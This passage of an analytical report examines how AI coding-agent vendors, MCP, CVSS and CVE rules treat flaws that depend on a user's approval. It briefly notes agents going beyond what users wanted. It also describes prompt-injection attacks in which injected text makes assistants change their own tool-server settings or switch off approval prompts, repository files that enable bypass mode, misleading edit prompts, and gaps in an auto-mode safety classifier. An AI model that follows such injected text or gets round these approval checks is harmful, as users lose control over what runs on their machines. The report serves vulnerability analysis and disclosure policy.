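It also isn't clear that OX's remedies would work. A software developer commenting under the Tom's Hardware article pointed out that an attacker who writes the server can move the harmful code from the start command into the server. According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, two of the affected products, Upsonic and Flowise, already restricted commands to an approved list, and OX got around both lists. A similar list in the SDKs might have failed too.

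OX Security's argument is stronger on who ends up with the problem. It complained in *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* that the risk had moved downstream "silently". A developer who builds on an SDK may not know that the SDK leaves checking the commands to someone else. Anthropic later revised its security guidance to recommend using such servers "with caution". SecurityWeek reports in *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* that this was the company's only apparent action.

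### Vendors who pointed to the user's permission

OX also tested coding assistants and found that text from an outside source could lead an assistant to change its own tool server settings, so that the attacker's program ran as a new server. In Windsurf, this needed no action by the user, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-30615. The other assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, asked the user at least once before changing the settings file, and none received a CVE for it. OX explains that, by the vendors' standards, the behaviour was not a vulnerability because the user "had to explicitly allow the file modification".

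Most of the individual replies are available only second-hand. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing product, quotes several of them:

| Respondent | Reply to OX, as flyingpenguin quotes it | Rests on the user's permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "An explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work", and a secure default | No |
| LangChain, maker of a library for building agents | Application authors have to check untrusted input | No |
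| FastMCP, a library for building servers | Starting a program is what the specification intends | No |
| Google, Gemini CLI | Known issue, with no CVE and no fix planned soon | No |
| Cursor | By design, because the "user must click accept" | Yes |

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* attributes a second statement to Anthropic, and this one does rest on permission. It says the finding is not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". ITPro presents this as an answer about MCP as a whole, but the reference to a file change fits the finding about coding assistants much better, since starting a server through an SDK doesn't involve asking anyone about a file. Anthropic may well have sent OX two answers to two different reports.

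OX objected that a user might allow the change without knowing what the new settings contained or what they were for. The advisory doesn't distinguish users who didn't read the new server's command from users whose prompt hid it, and only the second group lacked an informed approval. A one-click installation that hid the command would violate a mandatory requirement ("MUST") in SEP-1024. It would be odd for a vendor to treat approval as permission when its agent adds the same server by editing a file and shows the user less.

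In a comparison of developer tools, Hirschberg rates MCP's protection as medium because Claude Desktop and Cursor require the user to approve each server and then need a restart. That rating was too generous for the command-line agents in TrustFall, which required only that the user trust the folder. Hirschberg prefers the model used by direnv, a tool that loads settings from a file when a developer enters a folder. It ties the user's approval to the file's exact contents and requires new approval after any edit. Hirschberg also notes that older tools were designed on the assumption that a person would review a configuration file before anything used it, but an agent can now write the file itself.

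In these replies, responsibility passes from one party to the next. The specification leaves consent to the host, and the SDK maintainers leave it to developers who build on the SDKs to check commands. The makers of the coding assistants leave the decision to the user. Anthropic has two of these roles, since it maintains the SDKs and makes Claude Code.

Handing responsibility for consent to the next party is defensible if that party can do the job. An application can request a user's approval, which a protocol can't do by itself. The user can decide whether to run a stranger's program, but only with an accurate description of it, and has no one else to pass the decision to. The more the earlier parties rely on the approval prompt, the harder it is to justify treating its contents as a minor detail.

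### Citing the specification in a report

Whether a researcher can use MCP against a vendor depends on what went wrong.

If an application called a tool without asking the user, the researcher can cite a SHOULD and legitimately ask why the vendor departed from it, but a plausible answer is enough to settle the complaint. The lower-case "must" in the overview makes the researcher's moral case somewhat stronger but probably won't change the outcome.

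A prompt that showed the wrong inputs for a tool call would be a better case for a vulnerability. The application would depart from the recommendation to show inputs, which reflects the overview's principle that users understand what they consent to. The specification also recommends showing them to prevent data from leaking out through a tool call. A vendor could still say that it never committed to following every SHOULD. But under the CVE Program's rules, breaking even an implicit security policy can amount to a vulnerability, and a vendor that advertises MCP support and displays the inputs has arguably adopted such a policy.

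Only two kinds of failure break a MUST requirement on consent or a closely related matter. One is a one-click installation that hides, shortens or skips the command. The other is an application that relies on an untrusted server's labels, for example by skipping the prompt because the server describes its own tool as harmless. In both cases a researcher can quote the rule, and the vendor can't answer that the user should have been more careful.

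MCP doesn't cover GhostApproval, the case that divided the vendors most clearly. MCP governs what passes between an application and its tool servers, and in that case Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity changed files with their own built-in editing tools. A researcher can argue by analogy that a vendor should describe its own tool's actions at least as accurately as a third party's, but a vendor that rejects the argument breaks no MCP rule.

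## When the client approves for the user

MCP recommends that an application ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, but it lets the application decide when to skip this step, and skipping it has become normal. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode since August 2026. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place, and the user sees no routine approval prompts. Sessions on Enterprise plans still start with approval prompts on.

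When a client runs a harmful action without asking the user, the vendor can't cite the user's approval of that action. It can only cite an earlier decision that let the client skip the prompt, and the user may not have made that decision.

### How an agent decides not to ask

The narrowest decision of this kind is an allow rule, which a user can write by hand or create by answering "don't ask again". Rules for commands are less reliable than they look because they match the text of the command. Anthropic warns that a rule to deny a command, or to ask before running it, won't catch the same program started another way, and that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

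A permission mode changes what needs approval for a whole session. Claude Code has six, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes. In terminal sessions, a project's own settings file can select some of them:

| Mode | What runs without asking | Can a project's file select it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Yes |
| Accept edits | Reading, plus file edits and common file commands in the project folder | Yes |
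| Plan | Reading, plus commands the classifier approves | Yes |
| Auto | Everything, subject to the classifier's checks | No |
| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance, with an automatic refusal for the rest | Yes |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no checks | No |

Even in bypass mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval before a few actions, such as deleting the home folder or running a command that matches an ask rule the user has written.

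In auto mode, Claude Code handles each proposed action in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because that rule would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
2. It approves reading, and edits to files in the project folder, except for protected files such as Claude Code's own configuration.
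3. It sends everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's proposed actions and the standing instructions for Claude. It doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so an attacker's text in them can't reach the classifier directly. The standing instructions are a weak point because a project can supply them.

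Claude Code doesn't leave every decision in auto mode to the classifier. It asks the user before writing through a link to a file outside the project, unless an allow rule covers the write, so the user still decides on the kind of write that GhostApproval was about. According to Anthropic, the prompt now shows the real destination. In November, though, a researcher reported that the Visual Studio Code extension still didn't show it.

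A sandbox can also replace the prompt, as it usually does in Codex. Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without a prompt even if the user has a general rule to ask before every command, but a rule that names a specific command still triggers a prompt. Codex and Cursor each have a mode called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak defend Cursor's approach by arguing that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

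In a company, an administrator can overrule most of these choices. Through Claude Code's managed settings, which take precedence over user and project settings, the administrator can set the starting mode, forbid auto or bypass mode, or make the company's permission rules the only ones that apply.

### Who switched the asking off?

Telling an agent not to ask for approval is a way of approving its actions in advance. This can shift responsibility only if the person who gave the instruction had the authority to give it. When an agent acts without asking, a triager therefore needs to know where the instruction came from.

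Suppose the cookbook's owner has told the agent to always allow title changes, and a sentence in a reader's recipe then leads the agent to rename all forty recipes. A prompt might have stopped this, but the owner chose to do without one. The vendor can fairly close a report whose only complaint is that no prompt appeared. It couldn't fairly close the report if the owner had allowed only title changes but the product had saved a rule allowing every edit.

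Claude Code makes the user's choice unusually explicit in bypass mode. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

Allow rules are less clear evidence of what a user meant to permit. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. Someone who allows Python so that the agent can run a test script may not realize that the rule covers any program the agent writes. Anthropic doesn't hold users to these rules in auto mode, and it says many people create them for convenience.

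An extension can also approve actions on the user's behalf. Some Claude Code plugins contain a component called a mod. On a computer without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve an action that the user's deny rule forbids. The user chose to install it, but few people would expect an extension to be able to do this, so installing it is weak evidence that they agreed to any particular action.

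An administrator's decision is real consent from the employer, but not from the employee. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An employer can decide how much risk to accept on its own systems, so a vendor can cite that decision, but it can't claim that the employees approved what followed. The employer's decision can also count against the vendor. A company can require approval for every use of a connected tool, and Claude Code then prompts for approval even in bypass mode. If a flaw let a session skip that prompt, the vendor couldn't excuse it by saying that the employee preferred fewer prompts, because the employee had no authority to waive the requirement.

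A project's settings file is different because the attacker may have written it. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* describes a flaw in which such a file could put Claude Code into bypass mode and suppress the folder trust dialog. An attacker could therefore approve their own actions. Anthropic fixed the flaw. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* notes that it made it easier for an attacker's project to use tools "without explicit user consent". In *CVE-2026-33068*, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC-NL) classifies the flaw as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision.

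Anthropic's before-or-after rule gives the same result, since the user never saw the dialog. But Anthropic now goes further than that rule requires. Claude Code ignores any project file setting that selects auto or bypass mode, even in folders the user has trusted. That adds two exceptions to the idea that trusting a folder means consenting to its whole configuration. A project can still turn on the mode that accepts edits, but that mode covers only the working folders, where users can usually review changes and undo them through version control.

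There is even less reason to treat text injected into the agent's input as the user's approval. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reported that an attacker's text could lead GitHub Copilot to turn off its own approval prompts (CVE-2025-53773). The user had not changed that setting. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and released a fix, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025). The CVE for Windsurf fits the same pattern, since OX Security found that Windsurf could change its own tool server settings without asking the user.

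GitHub declined one report about hostile content in a project, but in that case the approval prompts stayed on. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records the vendor's view that Visual Studio Code's folder trust feature should deal with the problem, so it isn't a security issue. The attack depended on the victim inadvertently approving one or more actions, so the dispute was about what those approvals meant, not about who had removed the prompts.

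Since August, the vendor, rather than the user, has often turned off approval prompts. A Claude Code user on a Pro plan who has never chosen a mode now starts in auto mode and sees one notice about it. If the classifier then allows a harmful action, only Anthropic's own model has approved it.

Anthropic can reasonably treat an ordinary classifier mistake as a known limitation, because it warns users that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. Bargury's comparison with malware fits this case well. But the user made no decision about the action, so Anthropic would have to close such a report on the grounds that its check sometimes fails. A flaw that let actions skip the classifier altogether would be an architectural fault in the product, and Bargury thinks researchers should still report those.

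The classifier's mistakes resemble the ones that researchers accuse vendors of making. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as approval to overwrite the project's shared history.

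Auto mode's record against prompt injection is harder to judge. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded in bypass mode, where no classifier was running, so the models must have resisted nearly all of the attacks without one. The tests show a clearer effect for Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

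### Whose approval counts on a build server?

Agents also run where nobody can answer an approval prompt. A build server automatically tests proposed changes to a project, and a company might have an agent review each change there before a person does. Some of those changes may come from strangers.

In an unattended run, Claude Code shows neither the folder trust dialog nor the separate prompt for approving a project's tool servers, and it proceeds as if the user had approved both. According to Anthropic, the project's hooks run and its tool servers start even in a folder that nobody has ever trusted. But Claude Code blocks any action by the agent that would need a prompt, unless something else, such as a rule or the chosen mode, has already approved it.

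This is stranger given that Claude Code still ignores a project's allow rules in an untrusted folder. The project therefore can't authorize the agent to run a command without asking, but it can supply a hook that runs the same command directly. For one check on where a settings file came from, Claude Code even treats an unattended session as if someone had accepted the trust dialog.

Utevsky tested the build server version of TrustFall with Anthropic's official GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code automatically on a project's proposed changes. The project's program started without human involvement and could read the credentials available to the server. Utevsky concluded that these runs have "no consent gate at all", because Anthropic's threat model relies on a dialog that never appears.

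A vendor could cite the decision of the engineer who set up the server. Anthropic advises people to decide what an unfamiliar project may run before they start an unattended session in it, and it documents several ways to keep the project's configuration out of the session. The vendor can fairly say that an engineer who read that advice and still let strangers' changes run accepted a risk. This defence is more honest than citing user approval, because nobody clicked to approve.

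This defence is also limited, because only the stranger who wrote the program certainly meant it to run. The engineer may have set up the server months before the stranger wrote the change, and agreed only to let an agent review contributions. If the engineer kept the default settings, it is hard to call the result a choice.

Anthropic already recommends a "bare" mode for scripts, in which Claude Code ignores a project's hooks and tool servers but still applies some of its settings. It says this mode will become the default for unattended runs in a future release. After that, an engineer who wants a project's hooks to run will have to turn them on. Anthropic could then identify someone who switched the protection off, which would give it a much better reason to close a report like Utevsky's.

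### What a recorded click shows

When a prompt does appear and the user clicks to approve, the vendor can't tell whether the user read it. Vendors' own figures suggest that many users don't.

Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic also says that the more prompts users see, the less attention they pay to each one.

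Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approving each action. In an Anthropic study from early 2026, new users had Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share passed 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Growing trust may explain the rise, but *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted in The Greek Courier, gives another possible reason for part of it. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, and people may have needed a while to set it up the way they liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have changed how they supervised it rather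 than lost interest.

Many permission prompts are unnecessary once a sandbox limits the possible damage. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, and the Japanese translation, *権限プロンプトの先へ*, reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

That helps explain why a 97% approval rate is such weak evidence of how carefully people read. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is dangerous and users approve all of the harmless ones. Users who caught every dangerous prompt would approve 99% of prompts, while users who caught only one in seven would approve about 99.9%. The approval rates would differ by less than one percentage point, even though the second group would miss most of the attacks.

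Anthropic contrasts users' 3% rejection rate for permission prompts with their 39% rejection rate for plans Claude proposes. The higher rate suggests that people read plans. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different one, while a prompt to run tests rarely gives them a reason to object.

An experiment can separate the two explanations, because the researchers know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were joining a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect.

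143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results probably understate how careful people are with their own work. The testers used a test environment, so a bad command couldn't harm them. Each tester saw only one altered prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they tired. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, and it chose clearly dangerous commands, which suit a classifier better than cases where the user's intentions are in doubt. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

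Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

The testers who approved the dangerous command gave an informed approval, because the prompt was accurate. The experiment therefore measures how often people overlook accurate information. It doesn't show that clicking through makes a prompt defective, even if most people would do it. If that were enough, nearly every approval prompt would be a vulnerability. A triager would be right to close a report whose only claim is that users approve things without reading them.

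The figures also weaken any vendor's claim that the click is strong protection. In August, Anthropic reported that people had approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands that a prompt displayed accurately. In November, it reportedly still called the approval prompt a sufficient safeguard when it closed the report about its Visual Studio Code extension.

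## How severity scores and disclosure rules treat a required click

Security teams were assessing attacks that need the victim's help, such as opening an infected document or following a link, long before AI agents existed. Software makers still fix these flaws. They usually rate them as less severe because the victim has to act, rather than closing the report.

The scores out of ten in CVE records come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns CVSS and publishes the full method. Vendors normally publish only the base score, which combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage follows. One input to the base score, User Interaction, records whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part.

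### What a click costs in CVSS 3.1

In version 3.1, which many records still use, User Interaction has two values. "None" means that the attack works without any user's help, and has a weight of 0.85. "Required" means that a user must do something first, and has a weight of 0.62. If the damage stays within the security scope of the flawed component ("unchanged scope"), the formula is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction
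- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]
- Base score = Exploitability + Impact, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If Impact is zero, the score is zero.

Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over a network (0.85), with low complexity (0.77) and no privileges (0.85), and completely compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability (0.56 each). The impact score is 5.87. If no click is needed, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, and the total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8. If a click is needed, the last factor becomes 0.62, exploitability drops to 2.84, and the total of 8.71 rounds up to 8.8.

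An attack that needs local access has an Attack Vector weight of 0.55 instead of 0.85. The lower half of the table applies the same formula to a flaw that only lets the attacker make limited changes to data, such as the forty wrong titles in the cookbook.

| Access | Damage | No click needed | Click needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Full | 9.8 (critical) | 8.8 (high) |
| Local | Full | 8.4 (high) | 7.8 (high) |
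| Network | Limited changes to data | 5.3 (medium) | 4.3 (medium) |
| Local | Limited changes to data | 4.0 (medium) | 3.3 (low) |

A required click lowers exploitability by 27% and doesn't change impact, so in these examples it lowers the severity score by about a point at most. The score is zero only when impact is zero, so a required click can't bring it to zero.

Analysts apply the metric the same way. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 05/24/2025* (2025) compares scores by the US standards agency's analysts with those from Wordfence, a company that issues CVEs. For CVE-2023-6500, Wordfence had entered "none" under User Interaction. NIST changed this to "required" because the attack involved browsing, clicking a link or handling a file, but the flaw kept its CVE.

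None of this proves that a particular report describes a vulnerability. Analysts use CVSS to score what has already been accepted as a flaw, so a vendor can say without contradiction that an approved action isn't a flaw and shouldn't be scored. But the vendor needs a reason beyond the required click, since vulnerabilities commonly require one.

### Accepted prompts in CVSS 4.0

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits required user interaction into "passive" and "active". Passive interaction is limited and involuntary, and the user doesn't override any protection. One example is running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the computer, which is very close to the flaw Mindgard found in Cursor.

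Interaction is active when the user consciously takes a specific action involving the system and the attacker's material, or overrides a protection. The examples include users who "dismiss or accept prompts or security warnings" before an action such as opening or editing a file. FIRST's scale therefore covers almost exactly the case that agent vendors argue about.

An analyst would probably choose "active" for TrustFall, where the developer accepts a folder trust dialog, and for the GhostApproval cases in which the user approved an edit. "Active" is the more natural reading even when the prompt named the wrong file, because FIRST's example doesn't distinguish accurate prompts from misleading ones. One could argue for "passive" in that case, since the user consciously approved a different edit.

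That also limits how useful CVSS is in the dispute. If a prompt displays a malicious command accurately and the user approves it, the attacker may gain as much as if the prompt had hidden the command. The two attacks would then get the same score, even though only one involves a faulty prompt.

FIRST gives opening a malicious document as an example of a local attack, because the attacker relies on someone else to open it. Opening a malicious project is similar, so an analyst might lower the score for both the click and local access. For an attack that does full damage, this lowers the score from 9.8 to 7.8, which is still high. FIRST also tells analysts to assume whatever configuration the attack needs. If an attack works only when approval prompts are off, analysts should score it with the prompts off and not lower the base score because some users leave them on.

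### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft decides whether to issue a security update for a Windows flaw partly by judging whether the flaw is severe enough. It rates severity using a "bug bar", a published list that groups flaws as critical, important, moderate or low.

Microsoft's bug bar defines "extensive user interaction" to include "clicking through one or more decision dialogs". Following a link in an email or opening a file without a warning doesn't count as extensive. Microsoft rates a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code on someone's computer as "critical" if the attack doesn't require extensive interaction, and "important" if it does.

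Microsoft adds that extensive interaction doesn't automatically lower every rating by one level, and never lowers the rating below "important" for a flaw that raises an attacker's privileges. Microsoft uses the distinction to separate attacks that can spread quickly from those that have to wait for a person, not to assign responsibility to the person who clicked.

For the same reason, the quality of the prompt doesn't affect this part of the rating. Microsoft considers only whether "a prompt of some form exists". An older sample bug bar from Microsoft also had four tests for warnings, including whether the warning gave the user all the information needed to decide. The sample contained the same sentence about ignoring the prompt's quality, so it is hard to tell how the tests were meant to work. The current bug bar doesn't include them.

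The content of a prompt does matter under a separate category, spoofing. Microsoft rates spoofing as important if an attacker can fake a screen that users must rely on to make a trust decision in a common scenario. One example is a "Do you want to run this program?" dialog that shows the name of a different file from the one that will load.

This entry is the closest match to GhostApproval in any of the severity rules. With "edit" in place of "run", it describes the prompts that Wiz saw in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity. Under this entry, the wrong name is the flaw, and the user's click is how the flaw causes harm. A triager who used the Windows bug bar for agents would struggle to dismiss the name as outside the security control.

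However, the bug bar covers Windows, and even there a high severity rating doesn't oblige Microsoft to fix a flaw in a protection it never committed to defending, such as User Account Control.

Microsoft also has a less demanding category, "security assurance", for a feature that customers expect to protect them because the company has told them, explicitly or implicitly, that they can rely on it. Microsoft lists failures of such features as moderate and may publish an advisory about them. An agent vendor with a similar category could acknowledge that a prompt was misleading without calling the prompt a security boundary.

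### Fake addresses in browsers

Browser makers have long dealt with screens that deceive users. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, normally lowers a flaw's severity by one level if the attack needs unusual or unlikely user interaction, according to its *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*.

Chromium generally treats an attack as an ordinary bug, not a security bug, if it needs an interaction that "a user would not realistically be convinced to perform". An agent vendor could reasonably adopt this rule, but it would exclude few reports about approval prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command that they could have read.

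Older Chromium guidelines give a high severity rating to a memory flaw that an attacker can exploit only after the user does something specific, such as granting a permission. The user's approval evidently didn't settle whether the flaw was a vulnerability. The same tier includes complete control over the site name shown in the address bar. Chromium gives a medium rating to a bug that lets any page bypass the browser's full-page security warnings.

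Most of the recent deceptive-interface flaws in Chrome rank lower. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes a June 2026 flaw in the screen where Android users choose contacts to share. A web page could use the flaw to fake part of the interface, and Chromium rated it medium. In July, Chromium gave a low rating to a similar Google Lens flaw that an attacker could use only after taking over the process that displays web pages. A third Chrome record on CIRCL has the same CVSS values as the network version of the cookbook flaw when a click is required, and these values give a score of 4.3.

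A misleading agent prompt could therefore be a real vulnerability without being urgent. Severity depends mostly on what the attacker gains, and writing to a file that controls access to the computer gives them far more than a faked contact screen.

### What bounty programs leave out

Vendors can point instead to bounty programs, which commonly exclude social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack). This is partly a rule of conduct to keep researchers from sending fake emails to a vendor's staff. But some programs also refuse to pay for findings that depend on a deceived victim, and a triager could count a misleading approval prompt among them.

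The exclusion makes sense when the attacker deceives the user directly, as in the fake job interviews, but it fits badly when the vendor's own prompt contained the false information.

A bounty program's scope determines which reports the vendor will pay for. A vendor may exclude a whole product because it has no staff to handle reports about it, or refuse to pay for a flaw because someone else reported it first, but the flaw is just as real in either case. Cursor's bounty program first closed Mindgard's report as out of scope, and the flaw later received a CVE and a fix.

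The CVE Program's rules for issuers separate bounty eligibility from CVE assignment, so a vendor cannot refuse a CVE request just because the flaw does not qualify for a bounty. A vendor that issues CVEs must let people request one without accepting terms that restrict what is needed to assign and publish it. If people can request one only through a bounty program with such terms, the vendor loses its right to decide first whether to assign a CVE. Its disclosure policy also may not prevent it from following the CVE rules.

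### The policies of 264 AI vendors

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines how AI companies write their policies on reporting vulnerabilities. The researchers searched for the policies of 264 vendors, taken from the research firm Gartner's lists for nine categories of AI product, and found 168 documents. For the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws, they sorted 422 passages by theme. Two of the researchers first coded 100 passages separately and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also traced 205 changes in older versions of the policies, up to August 2025.

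Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no public channel for reports, 40% ran a program that paid bounties, and about 16% had a disclosure program that paid nothing. A flaw can be a vulnerability even if reporting it earns no bounty. Otherwise, products from vendors in the last group would never have vulnerabilities.

The next table gives the number of times policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope:

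| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws defined by the protection that failed, and less willing to accept those defined by a technique or a kind of bad output. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a researcher reporting a misleading prompt should describe the protection that failed. "The agent changed a file that the user hadn't authorized it to change" fits the types that no policy excluded, while "Prompt injection made the user approve a bad edit" could lead to a dispute about prompt injection.

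The study has no category for misleading prompts or approved actions, so it can't show how many vendors accept reports about them. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Piao and colleagues put Cursor among the 115 "silent" vendors, but note that it had fixed a flaw in which prompt injection led its agent to run code.

They also quote the program terms of the five companies whose decisions matter most here. None of the quoted terms mentions an action that the user approved. The nearest passages are these:

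| Vendor | Terms in the study, up to August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seeks "any reports on model safety concerns" |
| Google | Excludes jailbreaks, partly because one only "impacts a user's own session" |
| OpenAI | Sends model issues elsewhere because they are not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" |
| Microsoft | Has a separate severity table for AI flaws |
| GitHub | Excludes some issues because it will "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off" |

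Google's reason applies to a jailbreak, because the user is trying to defeat the model's rules, but not to an attack like SymJack, which a stranger planned. OpenAI's reason doesn't apply to a faulty approval prompt, which is a separate defect that a programmer can fix directly. GitHub's reason is the most useful for a vendor that wants to decline such reports, because a company can openly accept a risk without claiming that the user consented to it.

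CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) advises every supplier to publish a disclosure policy and to define how it triages reports, fixes flaws and assigns CVEs. Security agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published the guidance in July 2026. A vendor that followed it could state in its policy how it handles reports involving actions the user approved, so researchers would know before they started work.

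### Which approved actions qualify for a CVE

A vendor that issues CVEs for its own products makes the first decision on whether a flaw in them is a vulnerability. The CVE Program expects it to use judgement, but the current rules, in force since August 2026, limit that judgement. If the vendor decides that a vulnerability exists, other issuers should agree. There is no matching rule for when the vendor decides that none exists. An issuer that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier, so that people can discuss the problem under one name. An issuer also may not refuse to assign one only because the product uses AI.

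Vendors can cite a rule that issuers should not treat "well-documented or commonly-understood" changes as vulnerabilities if an authorized user made them while the product was running or by changing a setting from its default. Approving an accurately described command is arguably such a change, and so is turning on a mode that skips prompts. But if the prompt named the wrong file, the user didn't know about the real change and had no documentation of it, so the vendor can't easily rely on this rule.

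Defaults get stricter treatment. Issuers should count a default setting as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising security behaviour that the vendor hasn't properly documented, but may exempt defaults that are well documented and widely known. Anthropic documents auto mode thoroughly, which helps its case. The default answer in the folder trust dialog that Utevsky tested is harder to defend because the dialog didn't mention the tool servers it would start.

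Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method is not normally a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor's implementation has a specific flaw. This rule covers the ordinary mistakes of auto mode's classifier.

Under the same rules, the link flaws in GhostApproval and DuneSlide could share one of Cursor's CVEs. Issuers count flaws separately if a vendor can fix them independently, and when in doubt they should assign a single CVE. What the user saw on the screen affects the count only if the screen needs its own fix.

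### Disputing a refusal

A researcher who disagrees with a vendor's refusal should first try to settle the disagreement with the vendor and can then escalate. Under the CVE Program's original dispute policy (2022), a dispute starts with the issuer responsible for the product and moves up through the bodies that supervise that issuer. A second version of the policy took effect in July 2025, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*.

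The minutes of the CVE Board (2026), which governs the CVE program, describe a dispute over a vendor's decision that a reported issue was not a vulnerability. The vendor was itself a CVE issuer. Another issuer took the dispute to MITRE on the researcher's behalf, MITRE put the two issuers in contact, and the second one eventually published the CVE. The minutes don't name the product or the vendor. Board members acknowledged that the decision can be ambiguous when the guidance doesn't clearly cover a case, and that researchers often can't see how a vendor reached it.

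According to the Board, the 72-hour period for assigning a CVE starts when someone determines that a vulnerability exists, not, as is commonly believed, when the researcher sends the report. A dispute about whether a misleading prompt is a vulnerability can therefore last much longer than three days.

According to MITRE, disputes over refusals to assign a CVE are common with vendors that assign them only to flaws above a certain level of risk. With such a vendor, a required click can determine whether a flaw gets a CVE, even if nobody mentions consent. If the threshold were a medium score, a required click would disqualify the local version of the cookbook flaw by lowering its score from 4.0 to 3.3. The researcher could still argue that the flaw is a vulnerability, even if its severity is low.

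Vendors find these disputes tiresome, sometimes with reason. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, reviewed a reported flaw and decided that it didn't merit a CVE. The reporter escalated the refusal, according to a notice from MITRE that bagder shared in a post. Another maintainer replied that everyone wants a CVE to list on their résumé.

Few published CVE records are openly disputed. In *All American CVE Rejects*, the security company runZero counted 31,103 records from 2023 and found 126 marked as disputed, or about 0.4%. It suggests that disputing a record may be too much trouble for most people. The count includes only disputes over existing CVEs, so it doesn't show how many researchers gave up after a vendor refused to issue one.

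The "disputed" mark is useful for cases like GhostApproval because it lets a CVE exist while recording the vendor's objection, with an explanation. Anthropic could state there that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, and readers could judge that for themselves. A researcher can obtain a disputed CVE without the vendor's agreement, but it doesn't oblige the vendor to fix anything.

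## A rule for judging reports that involve an approval

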